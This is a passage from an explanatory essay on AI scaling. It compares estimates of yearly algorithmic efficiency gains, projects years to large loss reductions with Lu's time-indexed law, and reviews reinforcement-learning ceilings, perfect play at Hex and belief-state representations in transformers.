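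More recent estimates use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score. Among models trained with the same recipe, the score rises by about 0.168 each time compute grows by a factor of e (2.718). Frontier models gained another 0.297 a year that growth in their compute did not explain. This is equivalent to cutting the compute needed for a given score by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The figure of 0.168 is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models. Using one family at a time gives a yearly factor of 4, 5 or 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50.

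*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI, reports the fastest declines in the compute needed to match an existing capability. For each level of a benchmark index, MIRI fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the compute used to reach that level. The median line shows the required compute falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The post forecasts a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

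Catch-up progress includes distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation is little help in reaching a loss that no model has yet achieved.

Other evidence suggests slower gains. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest accuracy attainable at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising.

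Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a controlled experiment that combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, training each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gives 44, but using both together reduced compute by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 per year.

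| Estimate | Measure | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Prediction of two standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | To 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Benchmark index, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 (forecast) |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
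| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including after pre-training | Recent | 10 | 2–50 |

### Gains that depend on scale

All of these yearly rates rest on the assumption that a saving is the same for small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by adding and removing individual innovations in small networks. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

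Much of the missing gain may come from the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. The LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move to transformers and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced with Chinchilla. Later changes to the transformer hardly altered its exponent.

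The result is a long extrapolation from networks with at most 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also measured an exponent of 0.093 for transformers, compared with 0.154 in the 2022 fit, which used different text and tokens.

If they are right, the rate of progress depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger transformers with a feature that always halves the compute needed. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't grow compared with ordinary transformers. The exponents of 0.154 and 0.178 were fitted to transformers and already include the benefit of that design, so applying the historical threefold rate to them counts part of the gain twice.

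Several papers from 2026 claim to improve the exponent. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made networks deeper partway through training. This cut compute by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

If both designs have the same floor, the compute saving grows as C^(1 − κ/κ′), where κ is the old exponent and κ′ is the new one. The projected saving grows from a factor of 1.55 to 2.7 over five orders of magnitude of compute, which implies that κ′ is about 5% higher than κ. That would raise an exponent of 0.154 to about 0.162. If the trend continued up to the compute the 2022 fit requires, the saving would be a factor of about 7 at the tenfold target and 14 at the hundredfold target. These savings are useful, but much smaller than those from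 raising the exponent to 0.20.

In the same experiment, the size of the gain depended heavily on the baseline. The largest model matched GPT-3 13B, from 2020, with about 20 times less compute, but it had only a 1.8-fold advantage over a current standard transformer.

Changes to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, have given mixed results. Ferbach and colleagues' new optimiser saved up to 40% of compute, and the saving grew with model size up to 2.6 billion parameters, but they cite work in which other optimisers' advantage shrank at larger scales. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), three optimisers had nearly identical exponents, and the better ones only lowered the constant. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues agree that improvements in the constant are more common than improvements in the exponent.

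### Lu's time-indexed law

To turn a yearly gain into a date, we need a law that includes time. Lu (2025) derives one in three steps in *The Race to Efficiency*.

1. Efficiency doubles γ times a year, so after t years a unit of energy buys 2^(γt) times as much effective compute as at the start. A threefold yearly gain means γ = log₂ 3, or 1.58.
2. If power use stays constant, the earlier formula for accumulated compute applies with g = γ ln 2, so C(t) = C₀ × [1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ ln 2)].
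3. Reducible loss is proportional to C^(−κ). Its value after t years, as a share of its starting value, is therefore

X(t) = [1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ ln 2)]^(−κ).

The 2025 paper applied this formula to the total loss. In the 2026 version, Lu applies it to the loss minus the floor, which is the form needed here.

If efficiency never improves, the formula becomes X = (1 + t)^(−κ), and cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes between 400,000 and 3 million years. If efficiency keeps doubling at a steady rate, the reducible loss eventually falls exponentially, halving every 1/(κγ) years, because compute grows fast enough to make up for its diminishing returns.

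Setting X to 1/r and solving for t gives the time needed to cut the reducible loss by a factor of r:

t = log₂[1 + γ ln 2 × (r^(1/κ) − 1)] / γ.

### Years to each target

Lu's efficiency term covers algorithms, software and chips together. The table therefore multiplies each yearly gain from algorithms by 1.4 for better chips. In the columns for growing spending, physical compute increases fourfold a year, which requires spending to rise about 2.9-fold a year. The same formula applies, with γ including the growth in spending. Each range covers the two scaling fits, and the years count from 2025.

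| Yearly gain from algorithms | Tenfold, flat spending | Hundredfold, flat | Long-document, flat | Tenfold, growing spending | Hundredfold, growing | Long-document, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35–41 | 73–86 | 128–161 | 10–11 | 19–22 | 32–40 |
| 1.6 times | 16–18 | 32–37 | 55–68 | 7–8 | 14–16 | 24–30 |
| 3 times | 9–11 | 18–21 | 31–39 | 6 | 11–12 | 18–23 |
| 6 times | 6–7 | 12–14 | 21–26 | 4–5 | 8–10 | 14–18 |
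| 16 times | 5 | 9–10 | 15–18 | 3–4 | 7–8 | 11–14 |

If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, developers would reach the tenfold target in the mid-2030s without spending more than they do now. With growing spending, effective compute would rise 12-fold a year, close to the tenfold rate that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls conservative. But spending that nearly triples each year would soon exceed the output of the world economy, so the longer times in the growing-spending columns are unrealistic. Times beyond about 15 to 20 years in the flat-spending columns are also unrealistic, because conventional chips would reach their efficiency limit by then.

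In a middle scenario, spending grows only until 2030. The projected run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would reach the tenfold target if algorithms had become 1,000 to 8,000 times more efficient since 2025. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the five-year gain is about 7,800 times, which is roughly enough. If it triples each year, the gain is only 243 times, and the reducible loss would fall to between a sixth and an eighth of its starting value.

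These dates depend heavily on the exponent. With flat spending and a threefold yearly gain, reaching the tenfold target takes 9 to 11 years under the two main fits. It takes 17 or 18 years with Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093, and about 26 with the 0.063 that Lu uses in the 2026 paper.

Lu's law also leaves out several things that would delay the targets. It adds up the compute of many years as if it all went into one model, although developers usually train each large model from scratch. This matters little when growth is fast, because most of the total then comes from the last year or so. The law also treats efficiency gains as smooth and E and κ as fixed, and has no term for a shortage of data. Lu calls the assumption of constant power optimistic, since fluctuations would slow progress.

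### Can the gains continue?

Estimates based on different methods agree that algorithmic efficiency grows several-fold each year, which is the case for expecting rapid progress to continue. Epoch AI doubts that this agreement is a coincidence, and notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If such gains continued and also lowered the loss, the tenfold target would be at most about a decade away, even if spending stayed flat.

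AI systems could also speed up the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations based on recent trends, though the model leaves out limits on the compute available for training and experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test, which would hold back automated researchers too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

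The fastest estimates of algorithmic progress, however, come from benchmarks, and a model can improve on a benchmark without getting better at predicting human text. Epoch AI's review credits early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with a gain equivalent to about ten times the compute, but this does not show that their average loss on ordinary text fell. Developers also choose training text that resembles the tasks they care about, which can raise scores on those tasks while making the model worse at predicting other text.

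Data quality may account for much of the measured progress. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, better model designs alone improved compute efficiency by only 1.24 times a year. At that rate, the tenfold target would take 22 to 26 years with flat spending. The 1.24 figure may be too low for large models, because the experiment used small runs and some designs help only at scale. The researchers also note that many innovations were valuable because they made very large runs possible, which a measure of compute savings doesn't capture.

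If the important algorithmic gains grow with scale, they depend on continued growth in compute. Slower growth in spending after 2028 would then slow algorithmic progress too, so multiplying separate trends for compute and algorithms would overestimate their combined effect. The historical rate of algorithmic progress may also include one-off gains. The move to transformers accounts for 72% (on a logarithmic scale) of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and matching it would probably take another new architecture.

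The data limit remains even if compute becomes extremely cheap. Methods that need fewer parameters or fewer operations per token don't change the data term of the scaling law. Only methods that learn more from each token can reduce it. On the 2022 fit, even an infinitely large model would need to be 2.7 to 130 times as data-efficient to reach the tenfold target with the data available by 2030. The hundredfold target would require at least 75 times the data efficiency on the refit and 10,000 times on the 2022 fit.

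## Reinforcement learning and small tasks, where the optimum may be within reach

Many selection theorems concern agents that act, so they require the agent's reward or its chance of reaching a goal, rather than next-token loss, to be near its limit. Developers also train language models on rewards after pre-training. The reward in such a run can get close to the run's own limit for less than a million dollars, though that limit may be well below the best possible reward.

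### Training on rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution earns +1 if correct and −1 if not. The training program subtracts the average of the 16 rewards from each one. If four solutions are correct, the average is −0.5, so a correct solution counts as +1.5 and an incorrect one as −0.5. After some rescaling, these numbers determine how far training raises or lowers the probability of each solution's tokens. If all 16 solutions fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

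A model that maximises reward should avoid human mistakes entirely, whereas the best next-token predictor reproduces them. Khatri and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's outputs fell steadily during training, as expected if the model was concentrating on fewer solutions. Reinforcement learning is therefore not a way to reach the loss targets, and it may well make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

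### S-shaped curves and their ceilings

Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate, the share of correct solutions, on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

- C is the training compute, which they measured in hours on Nvidia GB200 chips.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit while the model, the training problems and the method stay the same.
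- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of the gain from R₀ to A.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of this run predicted the second half closely. According to the fitted constants, the run had made 93% of its possible gain by the halfway point and 97.7% by the end. Repeating the run would cost about $675,000 at $6.75 an hour, the September 2026 rental price of a B200 chip from the same generation.

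Far beyond the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B). B is 1.70 for this run, so cutting the remaining distance tenfold takes about four times the compute. The same cut in a language model's reducible loss takes 400,000 to 3 million times the compute.

But the ceiling of this run is a pass rate of 0.645. Even with unlimited compute, more than a third of the model's solutions would be wrong, although a perfect solver would score close to 1. The next table gives the fitted constants for several variants and the compute each would need to make 99% of its possible gain.

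| Variant | Ceiling A | GPU-hours to half the gain | B | GPU-hours to 99% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 28,000 |
| Larger batches (the longest run) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 160,000 |
| Longer solutions, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 130,000 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 69,000 |
| Programming problems, from a run on mathematics and code | 0.615 | 1,675 | 1.09 | 110,000 |

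The ceilings have an error margin of about 0.02. Larger batches and longer solutions both raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so a developer who compared short runs would have chosen the wrong settings. In an earlier version of the method, using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A ceiling is the best result for one model and one method, so a run that has almost reached it may still be far from optimal at the task.

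The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires a minimum success rate on every goal. An average of 0.645 doesn't guarantee this, because a model could reach it by always solving 64.5% of the problems and never solving the rest.

The estimated ceiling depends on the type of curve fitted. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the longest run, using data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and got a ceiling of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered this to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 in both cases, and the rest of the run supported it.

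Most runs end too early for such a check. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only at budgets far larger than most researchers have. The paper considers a simpler law as well, in which performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Both laws explained more than 99% of the variation in its data on average. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. A developer whose run is still on the straight part of the curve cannot tell where the ceiling is.

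### Slower gains across generations of models

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models. Letting o1 use 100 times as much compute when answering raised its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000 times.

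Ord assumes that using 1,000 times as much compute to answer improves performance about as much as using 100 times as much in pre-training. Reinforcement learning compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as answering compute for the same gain, so it would take a millionfold increase to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training.

Developers could accept such inefficient gains while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. If it starts at 1% of the pre-training compute, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total. But xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggests that pre-training and reinforcement learning used about equal compute, in which case a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, a millionfold increase would take 2.5 × 10³² FLOP, slightly more than the refitted scaling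 law requires for the tenfold target.

The factor of a million is very uncertain. One of Ord's two sources for the conversion to pre-training is a study of the board game Hex, which found that ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the compute used during play. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth a 225-fold increase during play, and the required increase in reinforcement learning falls from a factor of a million to about 50,000. The slope for training comes mainly from one company's results on one competition. Ord also compares GPT-5 with o3, but he uses the pattern he is testing to infer how much more reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

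Better methods could lower the requirement further, as the higher ceilings in Khatri and colleagues' experiments show. But even at 50,000 times, the run would need about 10³¹ FLOP, roughly 60 times as much as the largest run projected for 2030.

The two studies seem to disagree about how fast reward rises with compute. In the longest run of Khatri and colleagues, a fivefold increase in compute took reward from 20% to 80% of its possible gain, whereas in Ord's analysis, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase. This is partly because they measure different things. Khatri and colleagues follow a single run toward its own ceiling, on problems like those it trained on. Ord measures accuracy against a perfect score, and his later comparisons span models that differ in more than their training compute.

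### Perfect play at Hex

In the board game Hex, single training runs can level off while the best achievable performance keeps rising. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero to train about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. AlphaZero uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, and the network learns from games the agent plays against itself. The program MoHex plays perfectly at these board sizes, so the agents' distance from the optimum is measurable.

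Each run followed a rough S-curve up to a plateau. Jones then took the best performance across all the runs at each level of compute. On the Elo scale, which predicts a game's winner from the difference between the players' ratings, this best performance rose steadily by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three.

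Unlike the frontier for mathematics problems, this line ended at the optimum. The best agents matched MoHex, although the win rate from each 128-game match is uncertain by about seven percentage points. On the 9×9 board, the fastest agent took just under three hours on one consumer graphics card to come within 50 Elo points of perfect play, which means winning 43% of games against a perfect player. Jones capped the compute for 9×9 runs at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a five-billionth of the compute of the starting run for the loss targets.

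The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If this trend continued, a 19×19 board would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than developers already use to train one model. A 29×29 board would take about 8 × 10³³ FLOP, more than the tenfold target for language. These are long extrapolations, and MoHex cannot provide a perfect opponent at those sizes.

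*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that the performance of AlphaZero agents scales in Connect Four and Pentago much as it does in Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that the straight line is a power law, because Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength.

We can't tell from these agents whether optimal play requires an internal model, because Jones measured how well they played and did not look for a representation of the game inside the network. AlphaZero's search also applies the rules of the game directly, so the complete agent contains a model of Hex supplied by the programmer.

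### Looking for belief states

Small prediction tasks are better for testing what a near-optimal network contains. Researchers can generate the data with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Because they know all the process's probabilities, they can calculate the minimum loss and the probability an ideal predictor would assign to each hidden state at every step.

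Suppose a process repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. Once a reader knows the position in the cycle, only one token in three is uncertain, so the minimum loss is (ln 2)/3, or 0.23 nats per token. A reader who starts at an unknown position has to work it out from the tokens. The reader's belief state is the probability of each position, given the tokens so far.

Belief states can differ even when they give the same prediction for the next token. Before seeing any tokens, the reader considers 0 and 1 equally likely. The same is true after reading "10", because the 0 may have been either the random bit or the start of a new cycle. If the next token is 0, the reader who had seen "10" knows that a 1 must follow, while the reader who had seen nothing gives 1 a probability of only two thirds. A predictor that stored only its next-token probabilities could not tell these cases apart,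 so it would make a worse prediction one step later.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether trained networks keep track of belief states. An earlier theorem implies that a recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token, must retain all the information needed to predict the future if it predicts as well as possible. It is less clear what the theorem implies for transformers, so the paper treats the idea that they also track belief states as a hypothesis.

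They trained small four-layer transformers on two processes, one with three hidden states and one with five. Their settings imply about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per network, roughly a trillionth of the starting run. They then fitted a linear map from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) to the correct belief states. For the first process, the belief states form a fractal when plotted as points, and the map recovered this shape from the activations. The shape disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

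The second process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the activations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept more information than predicting the next token requires. This information was spread over several layers, none of which contained all of it.

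The map became more accurate for both processes as the loss approached its theoretical minimum. The structure emerged gradually during training.

A low loss does not guarantee the linear representation of belief states that Shai and colleagues found. They cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second process perfectly but does not represent its belief states linearly. Optimal prediction may require the information in those belief states, but how training works must help explain why the representation is linear.

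The network's design also matters. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied single-layer transformers trained on the first type of process. An ideal observer updates its belief one token at a time, but a transformer's attention processes earlier tokens in parallel. It adds a separate correction for each token, and in one example a token's weight fell by 45% with each step further back. The resulting pattern was also a fractal but differed from the ideal one. The next part of the layer brought it close to the correct belief states. The theory of optimal prediction described this end result, but explaining the intermediate pattern required the constraints of the architecture.

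### Structure before the optimum

Later experiments found belief states in models whose predictions were clearly not optimal. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models 20,000-token sequences from hidden Markov models. They did no further training, so each model had to work out the process from the sequence alone. Of the 40 processes, 30 were new designs that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

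Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. At that point, Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, was typically about as accurate as a predictor that knows the process but sees only the last three to five tokens. Yet a linear map recovered the belief states from the activations of all six models, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. The activations of most models also contained enough information for better predictions than the models gave. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief encoded in the activations with a different one, the predictions changed to match.

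This result calls for caution, partly because Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict fairly well. Linear maps can also show apparent structure where none exists, and they recovered belief states surprisingly well even from sequences in which each token depended on at most the one before it. Sequences from the full process still gave better results in most cases. The researchers could not establish whether the extra belief information affects predictions beyond the next token.

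*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text closer to ordinary language, written by another model as it was steered through eight hidden states. The trained model's activations contained a noisier version of an ideal observer's beliefs, although only the ideal observer had access to the steered model.

These findings fit the view that optimal prediction guarantees this information is present, but that a model can also contain it without predicting optimally. An argument from optimality could therefore reach a true conclusion about a model that is far from the loss targets, but the theorem would not justify that conclusion. Some other fact about training would have to explain why the structure appears early, and nobody has shown that every structure an optimal predictor would need does appear early.

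### Why a narrow optimum does not extend to language

An agent that plays perfect Hex on a 9×9 board is near-optimal only at that game on that board size. A network trained on one hidden Markov model is near-optimal for the sequences that process produces, and Shai and colleagues used sequences of only ten tokens. If the random token in the 0–1–random cycle became 1 in 90% of cases, a network trained only on the old process would make poor predictions, however low its training loss. Even the Hex result depends on which positions come up, because a match between strong players does not test the agent in positions that strong players avoid.

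A model trained on more varied data can adapt to more processes, so its loss can be low in more situations, though rare tasks remain an exception. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that adapting to new context is a predictable result of next-token training, and that how well a model adapts to a given task depends on the full set of tasks in its training data.

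Language also differs from the small tasks in kind. Shai and colleagues argue that a model with the minimum loss needs at least as many activation dimensions as the simplest process that generates the data has states. Their networks had 64 dimensions for at most five states. For natural language, or even a realistic board game, they expect the number of dimensions required to exceed what the network has, so the network must compress its representation of the belief states and lose some information. A theorem about perfect predictors does not determine which information is lost, and the small experiments cannot show it because their networks did not need to compress.
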